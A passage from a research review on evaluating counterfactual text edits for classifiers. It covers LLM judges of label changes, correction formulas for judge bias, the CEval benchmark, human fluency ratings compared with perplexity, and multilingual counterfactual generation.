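Two judges may both find that the label changed in 80% of the texts, yet agree on only 60% of the texts. Someone who wants to use the labels, and not just the rate, needs to compare the judges' labels text by text.

### Do better judges give better training data?

In a further experiment, each judge labelled counterfactuals for training. The researchers trained a new BERT classifier on 500 original texts and their counterfactuals, then tested it on ordinary texts. On news, accuracy was 76.6% without counterfactuals and 77.4% to 88.1% with them. For all five generators, the best labels came from the fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, although these judges' labels usually differed most from people's on news.

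The researchers suggest that a BERT classifier learns more easily from a judge with a similar architecture. It may also matter that the fine-tuned judges had learned the dataset's conventions. These judges reached F1 scores of about 95% on the original news articles, while no large language model exceeded 85%. Convention partly determines whether a story about software sales counts as "business" or "science/technology", and the participants had no special training in these conventions.

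The new classifiers were also tested on counterfactuals labeled by people, where a judge that agrees closely with people should have helped most. On news, all 35 classifiers trained with edits scored between 23.5% and 30.1%, while the one trained without edits scored 30.7%. Random guessing among the four topics would score 25%, so this test is of little use for separating good judges from bad ones. Judges that agreed more with people tended to produce better classifiers, but the correlation was only 0.41 on news and weaker on the other datasets.

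### Suggesting the answer to the judge

How the question is put to the judge also matters. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human-written counterfactuals, each with a label, and asked whether the label fitted the text. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong. The table gives the percentage of labels that each model partly or fully accepted.

| Judge and task | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
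|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, film reviews | 96.4 | 22.6 |
| GPT-3.5, NLI premises | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-3.5, NLI hypotheses | 98.6 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4, film reviews | 92.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4, NLI premises | 87.7 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4, NLI hypotheses | 95.5 | 42.1 |

On NLI, GPT-3.5 accepted almost any label. GPT-4 did much better but still accepted about two in five wrong labels, usually with high confidence. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current judges. The experiment's design is still useful because it includes wrong labels, and a judge shown only correct ones can get a perfect score by always agreeing.

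One remedy is to hide the intended label from the judge. For *DISCO* (2022), which used GPT-3 to generate NLI counterfactuals, three annotators labelled each new sentence pair without seeing the original, and the majority decided. This prevents judges from simply agreeing with the intended label, but they can still choose the wrong one. When Nguyen and colleagues also tried this with their models, GPT-4 chose the correct label for 59.3% of the edited premises and 75.8% of the edited hypotheses.

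GPT-4 also gave its own edits the highest average scores on NLI and hate speech. The researchers looked at 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had rated its own edit above an expert's on every criterion, and disagreed with it on 12. GPT-4 had often removed violent or sexual content unrelated to the review's verdict, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it favor the cleaner text. They picked these reviews because of GPT-4's scores, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate of how often it misjudges edits.

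Some researchers nevertheless see an advantage in using one model for both jobs. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a finance study, Llama 3 70B rewrote transcripts and a second copy of it checked the results. The study argues that this makes the comparisons more reliable because the writer and judge represent meaning in the same way. But they may also make the same errors. If the writer misclassifies a new phrase as confident, the judge probably will too.

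A judge unrelated to the generator can still be too weak for the task, as Qwen2.5-7B was in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested it with counterfactuals. Mistral-7B wrote pairs of replies, one that met a stated criterion and one that violated it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each reply separately. Its verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of the 493 pairs, in the wrong direction for 17.8%, and not at all for the rest.

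### Correcting or replacing the judge

If a judge's mistakes are regular enough, a researcher can correct the flip rate for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating the judge's errors on a set of texts that people have labelled, then reporting a corrected rate with a confidence interval. In the simplest case, suppose the judge accepts a share $s$ of successful edits and a share $f$ of failed ones. If the true flip rate is $t$, the judge reports

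$$r = s\,t + f\,(1-t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

GPT-4's figures for premises are $s = 0.877$ and $f = 0.405$, so a generator that succeeds half the time would get a reported flip rate of 64.1%, which the formula corrects to 50%. For GPT-3.5, $s$ and $f$ are only 0.05 apart, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 20 points in the corrected rate. The formula can remove a judge's bias, but the corrected rate is unreliable if the judge barely distinguishes success from failure. The formula also corrects only the overall rate, while a training set or contrast set needs the right label on each text.

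For that purpose, the researcher has to know whether the model can stand in for a human annotator. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test that needs at least three human labels per text. It draws three of these labels, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement among the three before and after. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ is the agreement with the model on the panel, the model should satisfy

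$$R_m + 0.1\,(1-R_h) > R_h$$

The second term allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. To account for chance, the test repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the texts, and the model passes if the inequality holds in at least 95% of them.

All 11 language models tested on CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews, passed. Agreement among people was 0.72, so a model's panel had to score above about 0.69, and the panels scored 0.77 to 0.79. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, however, models passed in only 71 of 201 cases, or 95 with the best prompt for each. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90. A researcher therefore has to repeat the test for each task. About 100 texts were often enough, more than twice the 45 used for each human figure in *Truth or Twist?*.

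Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2, since a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. The test also cannot detect a mistake that people and the model share. Passing on CEBaB, where people wrote the edits, doesn't show that a model can judge the stranger sentences a generator may produce, so the test should use texts from the generator whose output the model will judge.

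### Matching the judge to the use

When a counterfactual is meant to explain a model's prediction, that model is the right judge of whether the label has changed, and *iFlip* and *Macro* both use it as the judge. The same is true when a model explains itself, provided that it judges each edit in a fresh conversation. This also applies to COFFEQA, where the student has to imitate the judge.

Ordinary training and testing need people to decide whether the label has changed, or a model whose judgments have been shown to match people's on the same kind of edits. The model being explained is a poor substitute. In one of *iFlip*'s experiments, edits selected because they changed BERT's answer helped almost as much as handwritten ones on film reviews, but they helped much less on NLI, where predicted and correct labels differ more often. There, training on hypotheses edited this way raised accuracy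 on ordinary pairs from 40.9% to at most 44.1%, while handwritten edits raised it to 58.4%. Not all of this gap is due to the labels, because the two sets of edits also came from different editors.

Test labels need more careful checking than training labels. A classifier can still learn from data with some wrong labels, as Howard and colleagues' loose edits showed. But a single wrong label in a contrast set makes a model fail the whole set even if it classifies every text correctly.

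A fairness test has to establish both whether the model's answer changed and whether the correct label changed. The first can be read from the model's outputs, but a person or a validated stand-in has to decide the second. In its tests of toxicity classifiers, *TIDE* (2023) assumes that a lower flip rate, meaning fewer changed answers, is better. But a changed answer counts against the model only if the correct label stayed the same.

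In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) divide the work this way when they look for shortcuts. GPT-4o removes a suspected shortcut from a text, a program confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the correct label has not changed. They measure how far the classifier's prediction moves only after both checks. A human reviewer agreed with Qwen on 94 of 100 edits it had accepted. The reviewer did not look at rejected edits, so the audit cannot show how many of those were good.

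## Do the scores agree with people, and does any method win on all of them?

Even a correct flip rate leaves out most of what researchers want from a counterfactual, such as fluency, diversity and closeness to the original. Someone choosing a generator would like to see all the scores side by side, measured on the same texts. The papers that introduced the generators rarely allow this. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, compared how four of them had tested their methods:

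| Method | Datasets | Scores | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Film reviews, newsgroup posts, RACE | Flip rate, fluency, minimality | Variants of MiCE |
| CounterfactualGAN | Hate speech, film-review sentences, SNLI | Reaching the target label, noticeable change, naturalness | Word deletion, Polyjuice and two adversarial attacks |
| CORE, which retrieves text for GPT-3 to edit | Film reviews, MNLI | Diversity, closeness, accuracy | Polyjuice, GPT-3 and human edits |
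| DISCO | SNLI, WANLI (another NLI dataset) | Flip rate, diversity, accuracy | Tailor, another data generator and human edits |

The four papers share no dataset or score. Two of them score edit size in opposite directions, because Ross and colleagues wanted MiCE's edits to be small and Robeer and colleagues wanted CounterfactualGAN's to be noticeable.

Studies that prompt language models are no more uniform in what they measure. Of the nine listed in the survey by Wang and colleagues, eight measured the effect on a model's performance, five the flip rate, three closeness, three diversity and one fluency.

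### A common test in 2024

CEval is a benchmark that tests different methods on the same 488 film reviews and set of SNLI pairs, all of which already had human-written counterfactuals. It uses a BERT classifier to check whether the label has changed, GPT-2 to compute perplexity, and GPT-3.5 to rate grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four programs. MiCE and CREST mask and refill words, GBDA is an adversarial attack that also tries to keep the text fluent, and Llama 2 received only a prompt with one worked example. These are the results for film reviews. The number of words changed is measured only for successful edits, and text quality is the average of GPT-3.5's three ratings.

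| Editor | Flip rate (predicted label) | Words changed | Perplexity | Diversity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62.1 | 48.4 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 84.1 | 47.6 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 44.7 | 86.6 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 73.9 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56.2 | 38.7 | 2.96 |
| Crowdworkers | 85% | 25.0 | 52.4 | 38.7 | 2.93 |

MiCE and GBDA, which can use the classifier while generating text, changed nearly every prediction. Llama 2 changed the fewest but produced the best text. The contrast was sharper on SNLI, where GBDA had a flip rate of 94% and a text quality score of 2.16, compared with 39% and 3.63 for Llama 2. CREST was an exception, with poor results on both scores.

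One short review illustrates the conflict. Every editor replaced "terrible" and "trash", and every version changed BERT's answer. Llama 2 and the human editors also replaced "screwed up", while MiCE and CREST left it in. That edit wasn't needed to change BERT's answer and increased the edit distance. But without it, the review praises the film and then says someone screwed up, which a reader will find incoherent.

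Which method scores better also depends on the dataset. On film reviews, MiCE beat GBDA on every score in the table. On SNLI, GBDA had a higher flip rate (94% against 85%), smaller edits and lower perplexity, and MiCE scored better only on text quality.

Changing a single setting can change the ranking. Llama 2's diversity was 61.6 at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes its choice of words fairly random. At 0.2, its diversity fell to 28.3, below that of every other editor, while its text quality hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between diversity and the number of words changed, so a high diversity score may mostly reflect how much a method rewrites.

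CEval introduces a score for how much the edit raises the classifier's probability for the target label. MiCE averaged 0.91 and GBDA 0.96, although MiCE had the higher flip rate. MiCE searches for the smallest amount of masking that changes the answer, so some of its edits end up close to the decision boundary. That is desirable in an explanation, because the edit did little more than was needed, but it lowers the score.

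The finding about text quality depends entirely on automatic judges. Nguyen and colleagues repeated GPT-3.5's ratings with Mistral-7B, and the two models ranked the editors almost identically. Both also rated Llama 2's text higher than text written by people, so they may share a bias toward text from language models. GPT-3.5's ratings also don't always agree with perplexity. On film reviews, CREST had the second-lowest perplexity but the lowest rated quality.

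### Perplexity against human readers

People did rate the text in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025), which used sentences from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. A classifier labels each sentence "hawkish" if it points to tighter monetary policy, "dovish" if it points to looser policy, and otherwise "neutral".

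They compared three generators. Polyjuice works without the classifier. PPLM steers GPT-2 towards a target label as it writes. RELITC masks the words that most influence the classifier and refills them one at a time. Each generator wrote five edits of each sentence, and the researchers kept the edit that the classifier assigned to the target label with the most confidence.

Native English speakers rated edits of 100 sentences for fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, and each edit received five ratings. Central-bank employees rated both fluency and plausibility, but only for five sentences.

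| Generator | Perplexity | Edit distance | Flip rate (predicted label) | Fluency, general readers | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 36.97 | 0.69 | 51% | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 90.98 | 0.31 | 34% | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 100.94 | 0.14 | 74% | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

PPLM had the lowest perplexity by far, yet both groups rated it the least fluent. RELITC had the highest perplexity and the highest fluency ratings, although general readers rated it only 0.03 points above Polyjuice. Polyjuice was best on a third score, the distance between the classifier's internal representations of the original and edited text.

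PPLM kept its large lead when Dobiczek and colleagues calculated perplexity with two models other than GPT-2, one of them trained on financial text. This suggests that PPLM didn't do well just because GPT-2 was used to both generate and score its text.

A better explanation is that PPLM writes until it reaches a fixed length, so many of its sentences stop in the middle. One ends "a single executive order during his first 100". Perplexity measures only how predictable the existing words are, so it doesn't penalize a missing ending, but the raters were told to mark down unfinished sentences.

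Only the two edit-distance measures, one based on characters and one on grammatical structure, correlated significantly with rated fluency. Among general readers the correlation was −0.21 for both, so each measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Part of this correlation may reflect PPLM, which changed the most text and left sentences unfinished. Among experts the correlation was −0.56.

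No score correlated significantly with plausibility, but the study used only five sentences and could easily have missed a real relation. The small sample also makes the experts' ranking uncertain. Polyjuice leads RELITC in plausibility by 0.33 points, about the size of the standard error implied by the published figures.

The experts' comments are more informative than their average ratings. RELITC changed "the expansion in economic activity is still robust" to "the impact of the response is still robust", which is grammatical and close to the original but has no clear meaning. The experts complained that Polyjuice made irrelevant changes and used bad grammar. RELITC and PPLM had learned the specialist vocabulary, so they had more opportunities to misuse it. All three generators averaged below 3 for plausibility, where a 3 means that the text has several mistakes but still conveys the intended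 policy.

Studies of tabular data have found a similar gap between automatic scores and people's judgments. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Seven automatic scores correlated only weakly with the ratings, the correlations differed between datasets, and combining scores didn't reliably help. The study had enough explanations to detect strong correlations but not modest ones. In a pilot study with 20 crowdworkers, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that people preferred the counterfactual selected by closeness in only 63.81% of cases. These results weaken the assumption that the smallest change makes the best explanation, but they don't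 apply to fluency, because a changed table entry has no grammar.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

Dobiczek and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for edits, giving it example sentences for both labels but no information about the classifier. Its edits to 25 sentences read well and changed the predicted label 88% of the time, more often than any other generator's. For example, to turn a dovish sentence about inflation into a neutral one, GPT-4o replaced "would edge down a little further" with "might fluctuate somewhat".

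These edits may still explain little about this particular classifier because, like making the service quick in the soup review, they might change any competent classifier's answer.

The automatic faithfulness score did not reflect this difference. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.36, ahead of RELITC at 0.32, although RELITC uses the classifier to choose which words to replace. Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the score depends heavily on the flip rate. If so, it mostly repeats what the flip rate already measures.

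The opposite failure is an edit that depends closely on the classifier but describes nothing a central bank would say. An economist may dismiss such an edit as a mistake and learn nothing from it. A generator can try to avoid both failures by searching for plausible edits that also show how the classifier behaves, but each added condition leaves fewer edits to choose from, so the search may have to accept a larger edit or find none.

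Part of the conflict comes from how Dobiczek and colleagues define plausibility, which required raters to consider whether a text fitted both the language of central banks and the target label. Suppose the classifier labels any sentence containing "moderate" as dovish. Inserting that word into a hawkish sentence would be a faithful explanation, but an economist would still read the sentence as hawkish and should give it a lower plausibility score. A rater who judged only whether a central bank could have written the sentence would have no reason to lower the score.

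Which failure matters more depends on how the counterfactuals are used. Training data needs to be plausible, while someone debugging a classifier may prefer an odd but revealing edit.

### Six languages in 2026

Newer generators have the same difficulty. In one of the tests in *iFlip*, Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles. The paper's own method, with combined feedback, changed BERT's answer most often (97.5%), a plain prompt kept the text most similar to the original, and a third method had the lowest perplexity. On film reviews, an easy task, *iFlip* came close to winning on all three scores. It changed every prediction and had the highest similarity, and its perplexity was 34.5 against the best result of 31.9.

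*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, from January 2026, extends the comparison to English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edited NLI pairs and sentences on seven topics to change the answers of a multilingual BERT classifier. No model or language was best on every score. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the topic sentences. For the last column, the model wrote its edits in English and then translated them.

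| Language | Flip rate (predicted label) | Perplexity | Similarity | Flip rate, translated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.2% | 46.3 | 0.85 | – |
| Arabic | 89.2% | 124.4 | 0.69 | 90.2% |
| German | 77.5% | 34.4 | 0.82 | 93.6% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 27.0 | 0.82 | 92.2% |
| Hindi | 89.7% | 4.8 | 0.83 | 90.2% |
| Swahili | 84.8% | 22.6 | 0.88 | 92.7% |

English has the highest flip rate for direct edits, Hindi has the lowest perplexity, and Swahili has the highest similarity. Translation raised the flip rate in all five other languages here, but across the study, translated edits were about 15% less similar to the originals and 38% less fluent, as measured by perplexity.

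The study interprets Hindi's low perplexity as superior fluency. That is doubtful, because the original Hindi sentences have a reported perplexity of 42.2, close to the 45.1 for English. Editing is unlikely to reduce perplexity ninefold, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers calculated the score. Perplexity is also a poor basis for comparing languages, because models split words into tokens differently in each language.

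The errors in the study also show why one good score can mislead. The models returned the original text unchanged in 6.7% of cases for topics and 2.1% for NLI. Such a copy has perfect similarity and reads naturally, but it is useless as a counterfactual. Just inserting "not" also keeps similarity high but often fails to change the label. A text that contradicts itself can change the label and still have fluent sentences. The models also sometimes answered in the wrong language, usually English, when asked for Arabic or Swahili. Perplexity would not catch this if the English was good.

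A higher flip rate didn't make the edits more useful for training. Direct edits changed the predicted label in 73% to 92% of the topic sentences but only 34% to 51% of the NLI pairs. Yet when the researchers trained on originals and edits in all six languages, NLI accuracy rose in four languages no matter which model wrote the edits, while topic accuracy rose consistently only in English and Spanish. In Swahili, accuracy fell on both tasks.

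The study attributes this to wrong labels in the training data, because many topic edits changed the predicted label but not the correct one. The topic results are also imprecise. The accuracies after this training are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests 99 test sentences per language, so each sentence changes accuracy by about one percentage point. Removing unchanged copies and texts in the wrong language raised NLI accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points in English, Arabic, German and Spanish.

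### Why rankings reverse

Wang and colleagues say the scores don't identify a best method partly because improving one score often worsens another. For example, when Mayne and colleagues asked models, on income data, for the smallest edit that would change their answer instead of any such edit, the average flip rate fell from 97% to 36%.

The other reason is that many methods filter out their worst results before anyone scores them. Some remove edits that fail to change a classifier's answer, others remove text to which a language model assigns low probability, and others remove edits that differ too much from the original. Four of the nine prompting studies in the survey use such a filter. Wang and colleagues point out that a method that uses GPT-2 to discard ungrammatical text will often beat an unfiltered one on fluency.

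Suppose one generator flips the label of 60 reviews out of 100 and discards the 40 failed edits. Its flip rate on the remaining edits is 100%. A second generator that flips 80 labels and keeps all 100 edits gets 80%, although it succeeds on more reviews. The first generator's 60 successes may also come from easier reviews, which would lower its average edit distance.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each attempt changes the label with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

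$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, at least one of five succeeds 83% of the time. Dobiczek and colleagues gave every generator five attempts, so their comparison is fair in this respect. But *iFlip* revises an edit until BERT's answer changes or it reaches a limit, while the plain prompt it is compared with gets one attempt.

Combining the scores into one number doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the weights and the scale. For example, on CEval's film reviews, either MiCE or Llama 2 can win when flip rate counts for 25% and text quality for 75%. If we divide the quality ratings by 5 to put them on a scale up to 1, MiCE wins by 0.67 to 0.65. If we rescale both scores so that the worst of the four programs gets 0 and the best gets 1, Llama 2 wins by 0.75 to 0.68.

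How much weight each score should get depends on the use. An edit meant as an explanation is nearly worthless if it fails to flip the prediction, however fluent it is. In training, one failed edit among thousands matters much less, provided its label is correct. Kalyvas and colleagues made a similar choice when they measured how much of an edit falls on evidence that people had marked. Measuring how much of the evidence the edit covers would have favoured larger edits. Some uses don't fit the usual scores. McNichols and colleagues could not use an ordinary flip rate for student writing, because their target was a grade on a scale rather than a different category.

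### What a shared benchmark could do

The best argument for a shared benchmark is that without one, nobody can tell whether a new method is better or was just tested on something easier. CEval uses the same texts and classifier for every method, so neither can explain a difference between two methods. It also includes a simple prompt as a baseline. A complicated method is hard to justify if it can't beat that prompt on any score that matters for its purpose. These comparisons are useful even if no method wins on every score.

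However, CEval covers only explanation and uses a single BERT model for each task. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the film-review model is overconfident. They also ran each method at its default settings, but MiCE and CREST both have a setting that limits how many words they may change, and changing that limit would change their scores. A more informative test would run each method at several limits and report the flip rate at each edit distance, so that readers could compare methods at the same edit size. It would also use several classifiers and report every attempt, including the edits that a filter discarded.

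A benchmark for counterfactuals used as training data should measure how well a model performs after training on them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5's edits in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, using small training sets. Accuracy on sentiment rose by about 11 points, but on TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two people or things in a sentence, the F1 score fell by about 4 points.

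One edit from a similar dataset suggests why. GPT-3.5 made a small, fluent edit that changed a flight that "departs from" an airport into one that "arrives at" it. But it gave the new relation with the flight and the airport in the wrong order, so a model trained on the sentence would learn something false. Fluency and edit-distance scores would not detect this error. A benchmark should also give the comparison models the same number of training texts, which Li and colleagues did not do.

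For explanations, the corresponding test is whether people who have seen the edits can predict the classifier's answers to new texts. If the benchmark uses ratings, it needs more than Dobiczek and colleagues could get from experts. If the ratings vary as much as theirs did, the benchmark would need about 40 sentences per generator, eight times as many as the experts rated, to detect a 0.33-point difference in plausibility four times out of five.
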